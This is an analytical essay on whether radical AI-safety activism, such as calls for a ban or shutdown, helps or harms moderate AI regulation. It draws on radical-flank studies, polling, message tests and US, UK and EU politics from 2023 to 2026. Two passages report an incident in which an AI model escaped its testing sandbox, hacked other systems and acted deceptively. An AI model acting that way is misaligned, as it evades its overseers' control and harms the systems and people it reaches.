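The headlines after April show that people associated the attack with AI safety groups, but not that those groups lost support. A Stanford report quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez and published three days after the firebombing found that 52% of people across the countries surveyed were nervous about AI products and services in 2025, up two percentage points. In the United States the figure was 64%. Nearly two-thirds of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. These figures predate the attack, and they measure unease about AI, which could stay high even if trust in the people campaigning against it collapsed.

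Pollsters would have to ask the same questions about AI safety groups, and separately about AI regulation, shortly before and after 10 April to detect a loss of support. Donations to PauseAI would be a useful check, but they would reflect the willingness of its dominant funder, the Future of Life Institute, to keep giving more than they would reflect public opinion. Even a clear drop would be hard to attribute to the firebombing, because the New Yorker had published a long investigation into Altman days earlier and the two shootings happened in the same month. If opinion recovered as it did after the Grand National protests, a survey in the autumn might not detect a fall in the spring. A temporary fall would do lasting harm mainly if legislators or donors made an important decision before opinion recovered.

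## How radicals can make moderates more acceptable

Radicals hurt moderates when the public treats them as one group. If people compare the two instead, a campaigner for safety tests may look sensible beside someone who wants AI research shut down. Supporters of extreme positions often say that a call for a ban "shifts the Overton window", which may be true but doesn't explain how the shift would happen.

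### What Overton meant

Joseph Overton was senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a think tank in Michigan. According to the center, prospective donors asked why they should fund a think tank rather than politicians, who can pass laws. Overton answered that politicians can pass only what falls within a narrow range of ideas, which he called "the window of political possibilities". He argued that a legislator who champions an idea outside that range will fail, so a donor who supports the idea should first fund efforts to make it acceptable. Russell (2006) was the center's first article on the window for general readers.

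Lehman, the centre's president, wrote in *The Overton Window* that the public sets the limits within which lawmakers act, whatever the lawmakers prefer. Advocates who aren't lawmakers can move those limits.

The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can back at a given time without losing public acceptance. It helps explain why a senator who privately fears superintelligence might say nothing about it, but it does not explain how the range moves. Overton was defending the work of think tanks, but activists now often use his name for the tactic of demanding so much that a milder demand looks moderate. An outlandish demand might have that effect, but it might also change nothing or make politicians avoid the subject.

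The range of politically acceptable policies can move without any voter changing their mind. The Mackinac Center notes that politicians are constrained by public opinion "or at least their sense of it". If legislators wrongly believe that voters would find a pause absurd, a good opinion poll could widen the range without help from radicals.

### Contrast, attention and bargaining

An extreme position might shift what people consider acceptable through contrast, attention and bargaining. Moderates' proposals look reasonable beside something more drastic. Attention to the extreme position brings the issue into the news and onto the agenda, where moderates can offer their own solutions. People in power also deal with moderates to avoid dealing with radicals.

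Contrast, attention and bargaining should have different observable effects. If contrast helps moderates, people should rate a moderate group as less radical and like it more, even though the group itself has not changed. Attention should increase coverage and debate, even if opinions stay the same. Bargaining should produce concessions, even from officials who detest the radicals.

The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", found what may be the best-known historical example. Waging Nonviolence (2022) describes his 1984 study of donations to seven major civil rights organisations in the 1950s and 1960s. According to Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, Haines found that white donors gave more to moderate black organisations such as the NAACP as black activism became more radical, contrary to talk of a "white backlash". The group's summary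 counts Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference among the radicals, which shows how much the label depends on which other groups are active.

Any of the three processes could explain the donations. Donors might have come to like the NAACP more, noticed the issue for the first time, or hoped that strong moderates would keep radicals out of power. Donors were also a small and unusual part of the public. Wasow found that violent protest in the same decade reduced the Democratic vote in mostly white counties, so moderates could have been gaining money while their political allies lost elections.

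Cause and effect are also hard to tell apart in historical cases. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) points out that a group may turn to drastic tactics because a moderate rival is already winning the public's attention. The radicals would then seem to have caused the moderates' success, even though that success came first.

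### Contrast in experiments

Simpson and colleagues avoided that problem with two online experiments on 2,772 people in total. Each participant read about two groups. The researchers varied the first group's demands and tactics independently, then gave everyone the same description of the second group, which was peaceful.

In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to eating animals. It either held marches and teach-ins, or it blocked traffic, doused delivery trucks in blood and entrails, and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. In the climate experiment, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. The radical version of the group damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

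When the first group used radical tactics, participants saw the second group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. In the climate experiment, they were also more willing to sign its petitions or attend its events. Party loyalty made no detectable difference. As in the activist's dilemma experiments, the researchers inferred the order of these steps from a statistical model.

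Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) independently reached a similar but less consistent result in *The Radical Flank*. Their participants read invented newspaper articles in which two groups were both peaceful or both violent, or in which the main group was peaceful and the smaller one violent. In Britain, the groups protested against a university's cuts to sustainable catering, and the violent one harassed people who ignored its petition and injured a security guard. In the United States, they opposed fracking in a Utah county, and the violent one rioted and vandalised the mayor's house.

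*Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) repeated the catering experiment with Americans. The table shows how much more support the same moderate group received when the other group was radical rather than peaceful.

| Experiment | Participants | Gain for the moderate group, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | about 1,100 | 0.14 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | about 1,650 | 0.14 |
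| Dasch and colleagues, catering (UK) | 485 | 0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, fracking (US) | 455 | 0.16, not statistically significant |
| Kane, catering (US) | 127 | 0.03, not statistically significant |

A gain of 0.14 standard deviations is small. In the climate experiment, it meant a rise in average support from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale. Detecting an effect of that size reliably would take roughly 1,600 participants. Kane's study was too small to rule it out, but it suggests that 0.50 was too high. His sample was less conservative than the British one and had fewer women, which might account for some of the difference.

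A more important limitation of these experiments than their size is that they compared a radical second group only with a peaceful one, never with no second group. They therefore suggest that moderates gain when a neighbouring group turns radical, but they don't show whether moderates gain when a radical group appears where there was no other group before. Participants also read about the two groups in quick succession, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge favours contrast. They add that over a longer interval, people's dislike of the radicals might instead make them think less of the moderates.

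Fuller and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found that extreme protests brought no detectable benefit to a more moderate climate group. They compared increasingly extreme protests, including blocked public transport and damaged infrastructure, with a control condition. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax. The evidence on harm to the wider cause conflicts. Simpson and colleagues found no fall in support for climate policies, and Anthropocene Magazine quotes one of the researchers behind the 2025 experiments on 178 Australian students and 511 British adults as saying that they found no loss of support for the wider movement either.

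### Extreme demands and extreme tactics

Simpson and colleagues' most important finding for AI is that radical demands had no detectable effect on support for the moderate group, while radical tactics increased it in both experiments. The researchers suspect that the public treats a group's actions as better evidence of its character than its stated demands.

Radical demands also reduced support for the group that made them. In the animal rights experiment, they cut its average support from 4.46 to 2.53, while radical tactics cut it from 3.94 to 2.99. The demand to end all meat-eating lowered the radicals' support about twice as much as blood-soaked trucks did. It did not detectably raise support for the moderates, although participants identified with them slightly more. Radical tactics also seemed to help moderates less when the demands were radical too. They raised support for the moderate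 animal group by 0.42 points if the radicals' demands were modest, but by only 0.05 if they were extreme. The climate experiment showed a similar but weaker pattern. In both experiments, the difference could be due to chance.

The best-known radicals in AI safety resemble the version of the group that helped moderates least. Yudkowsky makes an extreme demand, a global shutdown, and pursues it by lawful means. If these results apply to him, his demand does little to make a reporting rule look moderate, at least to members of the public who read about both.

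The political scientist Gabor Simonovits argued in 2017 that extreme policy proposals can make milder ones look more centrist, which is the effect that supporters of an AI ban hope for. But people can regard a policy as centrist and still oppose it. Dasch and colleagues also cite Schifeling and Hoffman, who found that a radical campaign against fossil fuels had improved how the media framed the climate debate. Extreme demands may change what journalists and politicians discuss over several years, an effect that an experiment lasting one sitting cannot detect.

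### The motorway blockade

In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the blockade. YouGov questioned them again afterwards, and 1,415 replied. Ostarek and colleagues published the research in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024.

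Between the two surveys, the share of people who supported the goals of Friends of the Earth, a large, more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) presents this as about two million new supporters and as evidence for the radical flank effect. The fund finances disruptive protest, so it has a stake in that interpretation.

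The rise alone is weak evidence of the blockade's effect, because the United Nations climate summit COP27 took place during the same fortnight. The researchers therefore tracked individual changes, and found that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Each additional point of awareness went with an extra 0.09 points of support. But average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, so this link accounts for about 0.02 points of the total 0.06-point rise in support. The figure of two million probably overstates the blockade's effect by a good deal.

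News of the summit might also have produced the link, by making some people more aware of everything to do with climate. Social Change Lab replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil would then have gone with greater support for climate policies, and it did not. This is a reasonable defence of the flank effect, but it makes the effect less valuable, because Friends of the Earth gained sympathy while people who had become more aware of the radicals showed no extra support for the policies both groups wanted. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative, though chance could explain it.

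Respondents answered questions about a radical and a moderate group one after the other, which may also have strengthened the contrast the survey was measuring. Outside a survey, few drivers delayed on the M25 would have had a reason to think of Friends of the Earth.

### What attention did for Just Stop Oil

The evidence that disruptive protest attracts attention is stronger, at least for media coverage. In April 2023, Extinction Rebellion, a climate group that had moved away from disruption, held a march at least a hundred times the size of any Just Stop Oil protest. Berglund and colleagues found that Just Stop Oil's small disruptive actions still received more coverage that month. In July 2023, after Just Stop Oil interrupted Wimbledon and a cricket match, 427 sports articles in British newspapers mentioned climate change, compared with a monthly average of 157.

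Some of this attention went to the group's demand, an end to new oil and gas licences. The number of articles mentioning such licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, following a surge in coverage of Just Stop Oil. The two main parties were arguing about licences that summer, which would have generated many articles anyway. Still, coverage of licences and of the group tended to rise and fall together in other months too, except when Just Stop Oil received the most coverage. At those times, reporters wrote about the protesters and their behaviour.

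Few people learned what the protesters wanted. In a small survey in July 2023, 83% of 250 respondents had heard of the group, but only 17 could describe its demand with reasonable accuracy. Journalists also quoted activists less often over time. In a sample of articles, most from April 2022 quoted an activist, but that share had roughly halved by June 2023, and many more articles quoted annoyed members of the public, businesses and politicians.

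Opponents also used the attention Just Stop Oil attracted. The Conservative energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" because it opposed new licences. Between May and July 2023, public opinion moved from favouring a ban on new licences to opposing one, mainly because Conservative voters changed their minds. Berglund and colleagues attribute this shift to the government's arguments about energy security, because so few people knew what Just Stop Oil was demanding. By the same reasoning, the group can have done little to persuade people to support a ban.

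By February 2025, opinion had returned to roughly where it started, and the new Labour government was pursuing the ban. The following month, Just Stop Oil claimed victory and said it would end its disruptive protests. This is partly why Berglund and colleagues judged that the group had not harmed its own demand, though they add that nobody can know whether the parties would have taken different positions without it. They were less sure whether it had harmed the wider movement. Only 16% of the public viewed Just Stop Oil favourably, but that figure does not measure what people thought of other climate groups.

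Protest can draw legislators' attention to an issue even when it does not change public opinion. The Climate Emergency Fund cites research by Olzak and Soule that linked increases in environmental protest to more attention from legislators. That attention could help a neglected issue, but it helps less once legislators already know about the issue and disagree about what to do.

### Bargaining and violence

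An official might bargain with a peaceful group, without liking it any more than before, because the alternative is a riot, a blockade or a much harsher law. One Black Lives Matter activist interviewed for *Legitimacy in the Repertoire of Contention* said that "a protest only works with the threat of a riot", and many others regarded Martin Luther King and Malcolm X as complementary figures. The interviews are good evidence of how activists justify riots, but not of whether riots win concessions.

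Grandy and Hiatt tested something closer to bargaining in a study of opposition to American hydroelectric plants from 1987 to 2019. A radical flank led to worse results for the companies where regulators had wide discretion, but better results where they had little. Grandy and Hiatt argue that discretion changes how strongly regulators feel accountable to the public. It may also simply be that pressure can extract a concession only from somebody with the power to make one.

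The evidence is less clear when radicals use violence. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock studied armed groups operating alongside mass nonviolent campaigns and, as Dasch and colleagues report, found no significant flank effect overall. Tompkins (2015), in *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns*, examined mainly peaceful campaigns with aims such as overthrowing a regime or ending an occupation. According to Dasch and colleagues, the campaigns with a radical flank made more progress but also faced more repression, which fell on moderates as well as radicals.

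An armed flank may frighten people away from a peaceful campaign, but a campaign that is already losing people may also drive some of those who remain to violence. These campaigns also differ greatly from the AI safety cause. A regime facing mass unrest may negotiate with moderates because it fears for its survival. A handful of people attacking AI companies would not threaten a government's survival, and the government could arrest them without conceding anything.

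Dasch and colleagues cite mixed findings from more ordinary politics. Green parties won fewer votes near the sites of environmental sabotage, and a riot in Barcelona reduced support for a movement against austerity. But researchers estimated that during the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, conservatives supported the protesters' main policy goals more when both peaceful and violent protests had taken place nearby. Violence does not always harm a cause, but these results give little reason to expect it to help.

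### Distance, audience and time

Contrast depends on whether people can tell the groups apart. In the fracking experiment, where moderates gained little, the article said that the two groups had once been one and had split over tactics. The catering article mentioned no shared past. Dasch and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the different results, although the experiments also differed in country, cause and type of violence. Simpson and colleagues expect moderates who openly dissociate themselves from radicals to gain more than the moderates in their experiments did. They expect the gain to shrink, or even become a loss, if opponents convince the public that the two are really one group.

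The audience also matters. In the fracking experiment, people who already sympathised with environmental causes supported the moderate group more when the other group was violent, while resistant readers did not. The M25 surveys provided tentative evidence of a similar pattern. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil tended to go with more support for climate policy among people who identified with Friends of the Earth, and with less support among those who did not.

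Mayrhofer and colleagues found the clearest division of this kind in their study of German news sites. They compared how coverage of the road-blocking Last Generation and coverage of the moderate Fridays for Future affected attitudes to Fridays for Future. In comments on the left-leaning *Zeit*, ten extra articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days raised the odds of a more favourable attitude to Fridays for Future by 7%, whereas ten about Fridays for Future itself lowered them by 10%. On the right-leaning *Welt*, articles about Last Generation lowered the odds by 5% and articles about Fridays for Future raised them by 4%.

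In the news articles themselves, attitudes to the moderate Fridays for Future became less favourable after a run of coverage about that group, but stayed about the same after a run of coverage about the radical Last Generation, so the moderates benefited only by comparison. The researchers suggest that journalists may tire of a moderate group when it is the only one they cover. If so, radicals could help keep the story fresh, even if they make nobody more enthusiastic about the moderates.

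These gains did not last. Over the whole period, every 100 articles about Fridays for Future went with a 14% rise in the odds of a favourable comment on *Zeit*, compared with 7% for every 100 about Last Generation. Among the readers who had reacted best in the short term, radical protest therefore did less for the moderates in the long run than the same amount of moderate protest. Commenters are more politically engaged than most readers, so the wider public may well have reacted less strongly in both directions.

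### How far this carries over to AI

Moderates seem most likely to benefit from contrast with radicals when the radicals' tactics are drastic, the moderate group is well known and clearly separate, and the audience is already sympathetic. AI safety meets these conditions poorly. Its most prominent radicals are extreme in their demands rather than their tactics, and many people could not name a moderate AI safety group. Social Change Lab thinks the effect may work best for large movements such as climate, where people can more easily distinguish the factions. The shared donors and staff that Leicht worries about add to the problem, because they would give an opponent who wants to link the groups real connections to point to.

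AI radicals might still do better than Just Stop Oil, because they can protest outside the offices of AI companies without delaying thousands of commuters. When Just Stop Oil concentrated on oil depots in April 2022, Social Change Lab found no negative effect on support for climate policies, and it speculates that this was because the campaign disrupted the public less. A sit-in at an AI company's office is closer to the depot campaign than to the M25 blockade.

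Researchers who join such protests may also risk less than they fear. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) showed 2,856 Americans accounts of a legal climate march or an act of civil disobedience. In some versions, an environmental scientist endorsed the protest or took part. Neither that scientist nor environmental scientists in general lost credibility. But the scientist's involvement did not make people more supportive of the activists or make the protest seem less radical, so the experiment offers little evidence that experts can make a radical protest respectable by joining it. AI safety researchers cannot assume the same results, because the public knows much less about their field.

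Peaceful AI radicals may gain more from bargaining than from contrast, because bargaining can work through their demands. A company that thinks a ban is a serious possibility might accept licensing or compulsory safety tests to prevent it. The ban must have enough support to worry the company, and the company must believe that milder rules would satisfy enough of the ban's supporters to stop it. Yudkowsky's position makes the second condition harder to meet, since he regards anything short of a shutdown as inadequate. Legislators who only want to show that they are acting would be easier to satisfy.

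Almost all the evidence on the contrast effect concerns support for a moderate organisation, but the AI safety cause needs laws and safer conduct by developers. The M25 surveys show that support for a moderate organisation can rise without any sign that radicals have increased support for the policy. Still, a brief gain in sympathy could help if legislators were about to vote on a moderate proposal, and an equally brief loss could cause it to fail. A group can time a march around a vote, but moderates can't control when a stranger attacks a company in the name of their cause.

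## Whether calls for a ban or shutdown have moved AI politics

In March 2023 the White House press secretary laughed when a reporter asked her about the prediction behind a call for a worldwide AI shutdown. In September 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligence, and the chief executive of a leading AI company called for a slowdown. Supporters of radical demands tend to credit those demands for the change, but any of several other developments in the same years could have moved politicians without them: AI models became far more capable, an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on its own) escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, workers feared for their jobs, and towns fought new data centres.

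### Two demands and a warning in 2023

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on 22 March 2023. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. They also made milder requests, including new regulators, independent audits, tracking of large pools of computing power and liability for harm caused by AI. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures.

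Yudkowsky thought the open letter calling for a six-month pause asked for too little. In his TIME essay a week later, he called for a moratorium that was "indefinite and worldwide". According to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, the reporter Peter Doocy quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" to the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She laughed and told him that his delivery was "quite something".

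European legislators took the pause letter more seriously. Twelve of them published their own letter on 17 April, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for international rules on 'very powerful' AI systems* (2023). The signatories were working on the European Union's AI Act and came from parties as far apart as the Greens and the conservative ECR. Their letter, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), rejected some of the pause letter's "more alarmist statements" but agreed that powerful AI needed "significant political attention". It promised rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and asked the presidents of the European Commission and the United States to convene a summit, but it did not ask for a pause.

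This is unusually direct evidence, because the legislators named a radical demand among their reasons for a moderate step. It fits the attention process better than contrast, since the letter drew attention to the subject and the legislators supplied their own solution. But they also cited the speed of recent progress and the public's sudden access to powerful AI, which had "prompted us to pause and reflect on our work". OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the pause letter. The legislators might have written much the same rules without the letter, perhaps a little later.

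The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, claimed a larger effect. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) says the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk" and lists what followed: a stronger draft of the AI Act, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. Except in the European case, the evidence for the letter's influence is mostly that these events came after it, and the institute has an interest in the letter appearing influential.

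In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, along with the prize-winning AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her State of the Union speech that September. Although its claim was extreme, the statement didn't call for extreme measures, so an official could repeat it without having to support a pause.

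### From a book to a bill

By 2025 the most prominent radicals were asking for a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published that September. Soares described early reactions to the book in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). The pair approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. Most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but as of June none would endorse it publicly, which means they still judged its message to be outside the Overton window as usually defined.

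Vice-President J.D. Vance was at least willing to discuss a pause. Shortly after he read *AI 2027*, a scenario about the rapid development of superintelligence, an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He answered, "I don't know. That's a good question," and then worried that China would not pause too.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a conditional ban on superintelligence. The statement has since attracted 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter. Its early signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon. A bill with a similar aim reached Congress eleven months later.

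In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems build better ones. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed him.

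The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. By November, Casar was describing a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

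Amodei published his own outline for legislation that November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a dominant company was using regulation to protect itself from competitors.

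The ban bill alone is weak evidence that a ban has become politically acceptable, because two legislators can introduce a bill that has no chance of passing. Amodei's change of position is more informative. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement about extinction that committed him to no policy, and in 2026 he asked for a law that would let the government stop his own company's training runs. He has moved towards the radicals' position, but he still opposes a general pause, and his proposed waiting period is shorter than the six months in the pause letter.

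### What else could have caused the change

Each of the likely causes should have left different traces.

| Possible main cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Radical advocacy | Lawmakers who met campaigners or read their work change position before their colleagues |
| More capable models | New demands follow new abilities and concern those abilities |
| Incidents involving AI agents | Support rises after an incident, even among people whom no campaigner has reached |
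| Job fears | Support rises most among workers in exposed occupations |
| Data centre disputes | Lawmakers with a dispute in their own area act first |

The content of the 2026 proposals favours the second explanation. Signatories of the pause letter set their threshold at systems more powerful than GPT-4, whereas the employees, Casar and Amodei all singled out AI that helps to build its successor. Such AI was largely a forecast in 2023, but by 2026 AI was doing part of the research at the leading companies. Amodei's title also resembles that of the employees' letter, which suggests, but does not prove, that insiders influenced him more directly than outside radicals did.

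Radicals can still claim some credit for the idea. Yudkowsky had warned about self-improving AI for years before it looked practical. By mid-2025 an elected official was telling Soares over dinner of a fear that it could lead to a superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map". Such warnings may have helped politicians interpret the new abilities when they arrived.

Disputes over data centres gave politicians a different reason to act. Gallup found in May 2026 that seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their communities. Sanders, a sponsor of the ban, also appealed to this opposition by endorsing a candidate in New Mexico who ran against a $165 billion data centre project. Motives are similarly mixed in Britain, where a report by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, describes an increasingly diverse coalition against AI, according to Public Sector Executive.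 The coalition's concerns include existential risk, copyright and children's safety online. Politicians who join such a coalition may not have been persuaded that superintelligence could kill everyone.

A large shift in voters' opinions is a less likely explanation. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of the 1,001 American voters in a July 2023 YouGov poll already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction. In Britain, the share of adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose only from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*. The larger change may have been in what politicians think the public would accept.

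Lawmakers could help by saying what changed their minds, as the 12 European legislators did, though their answers couldn't be taken entirely at face value. A senator convinced by Yudkowsky would have good reason to credit a Nobel laureate instead, and one worried about angry constituents might prefer to cite a book.

Campaigners could collect better evidence themselves. ControlAI, a campaign group that warns about extinction and has three full-time staff, has won public support for AI safety measures from more than a hundred British parliamentarians across several parties. This suggests that direct argument can move legislators, but some of them might have given their support anyway. If such a group chose at random which offices to visit first, it could compare the legislators it had briefed with those still waiting. Both sets would have seen the same news about AI, so a difference in their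 public positions would show the effect of the briefings.

### How the extinction message performs

The extinction message has done badly in tests on the general public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages at random and chose the most and least compelling.

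Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst overall. The abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", which is a slight overstatement because it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The researchers suggest three reasons: reminders of death make people defensive, most people underestimate exponential growth, and people engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. They also note that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, while searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. If the letters moved politics by attracting attention, that attention came mainly from journalists and officials.

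This kind of test ranks messages against one another. The test had no group that saw no message, so even the message that came last may have made people more willing to act. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to present a theme. One badly received line about an AI therapist worsened the results for the whole mental health theme, and poor wording could have done the same to existential risk. A compelling message also doesn't always lead to action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

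Social Change Lab ran a stronger test in Britain in 2026. Its funding application, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, had explained the need for one by describing a "mobilization gap" between widespread concern about AI and the small number of people who campaign about it. The group randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of all participants later signed a real petition for AI regulation.

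The two tests gave similar results for extinction but not for jobs, which came first in the American test and well behind environmental harm in the British one. Trippenbach and colleagues did not include environmental harm among the themes in the American test, so the jobs messages were not ranked against it. The ranking of everyday harms may also differ by country or change with the news. Social Change Lab warned in its application that messages which work in an experiment may fail to mobilise people outside it.

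A message that does poorly in these tests does not necessarily backfire. Critics have long worried that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and found that reading about existential risk raised people's concern about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms. On this evidence, a campaigner who leads with extinction may miss a chance to recruit people, but does not turn them against other AI rules.

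### What one incident added

A real accident seems to make catastrophe more believable than an expert's warning. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. In the first round, in late July 2026, the firm tested a script that gave warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

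For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, named after a website where developers share AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its closed testing environment, or "sandbox", hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that participants no longer dismissed future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

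Between rounds, the researchers also dropped the script's claim that AI makes people dumber, and added a claim that it is dehumanising and an acknowledgement that the risks sounded like science fiction. The participants were small discussion groups, not a random sample of voters. The incident was probably an important cause of the difference, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the rest of the new script.

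Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they feared a future catastrophe. The policies included government tests of AI systems for risks, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis. Because participants already supported these moderate rules, the finding weakens the claim that campaigners must first shift the public towards a ban to win them. It is weaker evidence on whether radicals are needed to persuade politicians, who have heard from industry lobbyists as well as voters.

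Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Such an agreement is closer to MIRI's position than to a purely national safety law, although Engagious did not ask the men about enforcing it with airstrikes.

### Believing and acting

An extreme argument can change what people believe without changing what they do. Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after an event at Harvard University in March 2026, where Soares spoke for about 13 minutes and then answered questions and counterarguments. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would end in extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate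 and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

These people chose to attend an event with an alarming title, answered just after hearing from one of the study's authors, and may have felt some pressure to agree. But the result is compatible with the message tests, because a newcomer who spends an hour on the argument, with someone raising objections, may respond very differently from one who reads a single sentence about extinction. Campaigners sometimes get that hour with members of parliament, but they will never get it with most voters.

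Kestin and Soares did not ask whether anyone had later written to a legislator or joined a group, and agreement alone is a poor guide to whether people will do so. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which covers five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China, found that people consider preventing extinction a priority and think it deserves far more resources. But the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and participants thought the risk would have to be considerably higher before preventing extinction should be the top priority. Trippenbach and colleagues likewise found that people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment.

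Attendance at protests fits this pattern. PauseAI's largest demonstration, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest in San Francisco whose participants "could have comfortably fit in a couple of BART cars", despite growing hostility to AI companies in the city. In Pennsylvania, a small-town petition gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because signing a petition takes less effort than travelling to a march. But the residents also had a specific project to oppose and a local council with the power to block it.

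### Soares and the California bill

People who agree about the danger of AI disagree about how much of it to mention. Soares thinks many advocates weaken their case by hiding what they believe. He argues that listeners notice when advocates sound embarrassed, and treat the warning itself as embarrassing. At a dinner with an elected official, Soares urged the other guests to speak their minds, but their boldest warning was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official later spoke about superintelligence.

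Soares's main political example is SB 1047, a California bill that he describes as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to demand stronger rules. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have survived.

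Soares draws the opposite conclusion. He notes that Vance had criticised regulation for protecting established companies, and that Senator Ted Cruz had said it would put the United States behind China. Both were talking about AI as an ordinary industry. Soares asks why the bill's supporters were requesting annual reports if they really thought that everyone might die. He thinks politicians sensed the mismatch and suspected another motive.

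Soares concedes that he and his friend each found support for their own view in the same events. Later events somewhat favour the friend. In 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires leading AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require safety testing before release, as the vetoed bill would have, so a milder bill succeeded where a stronger one had failed. But AI had advanced for a year between the two bills, and Soares could reply that blunter warnings during that year had made SB 53 look modest.

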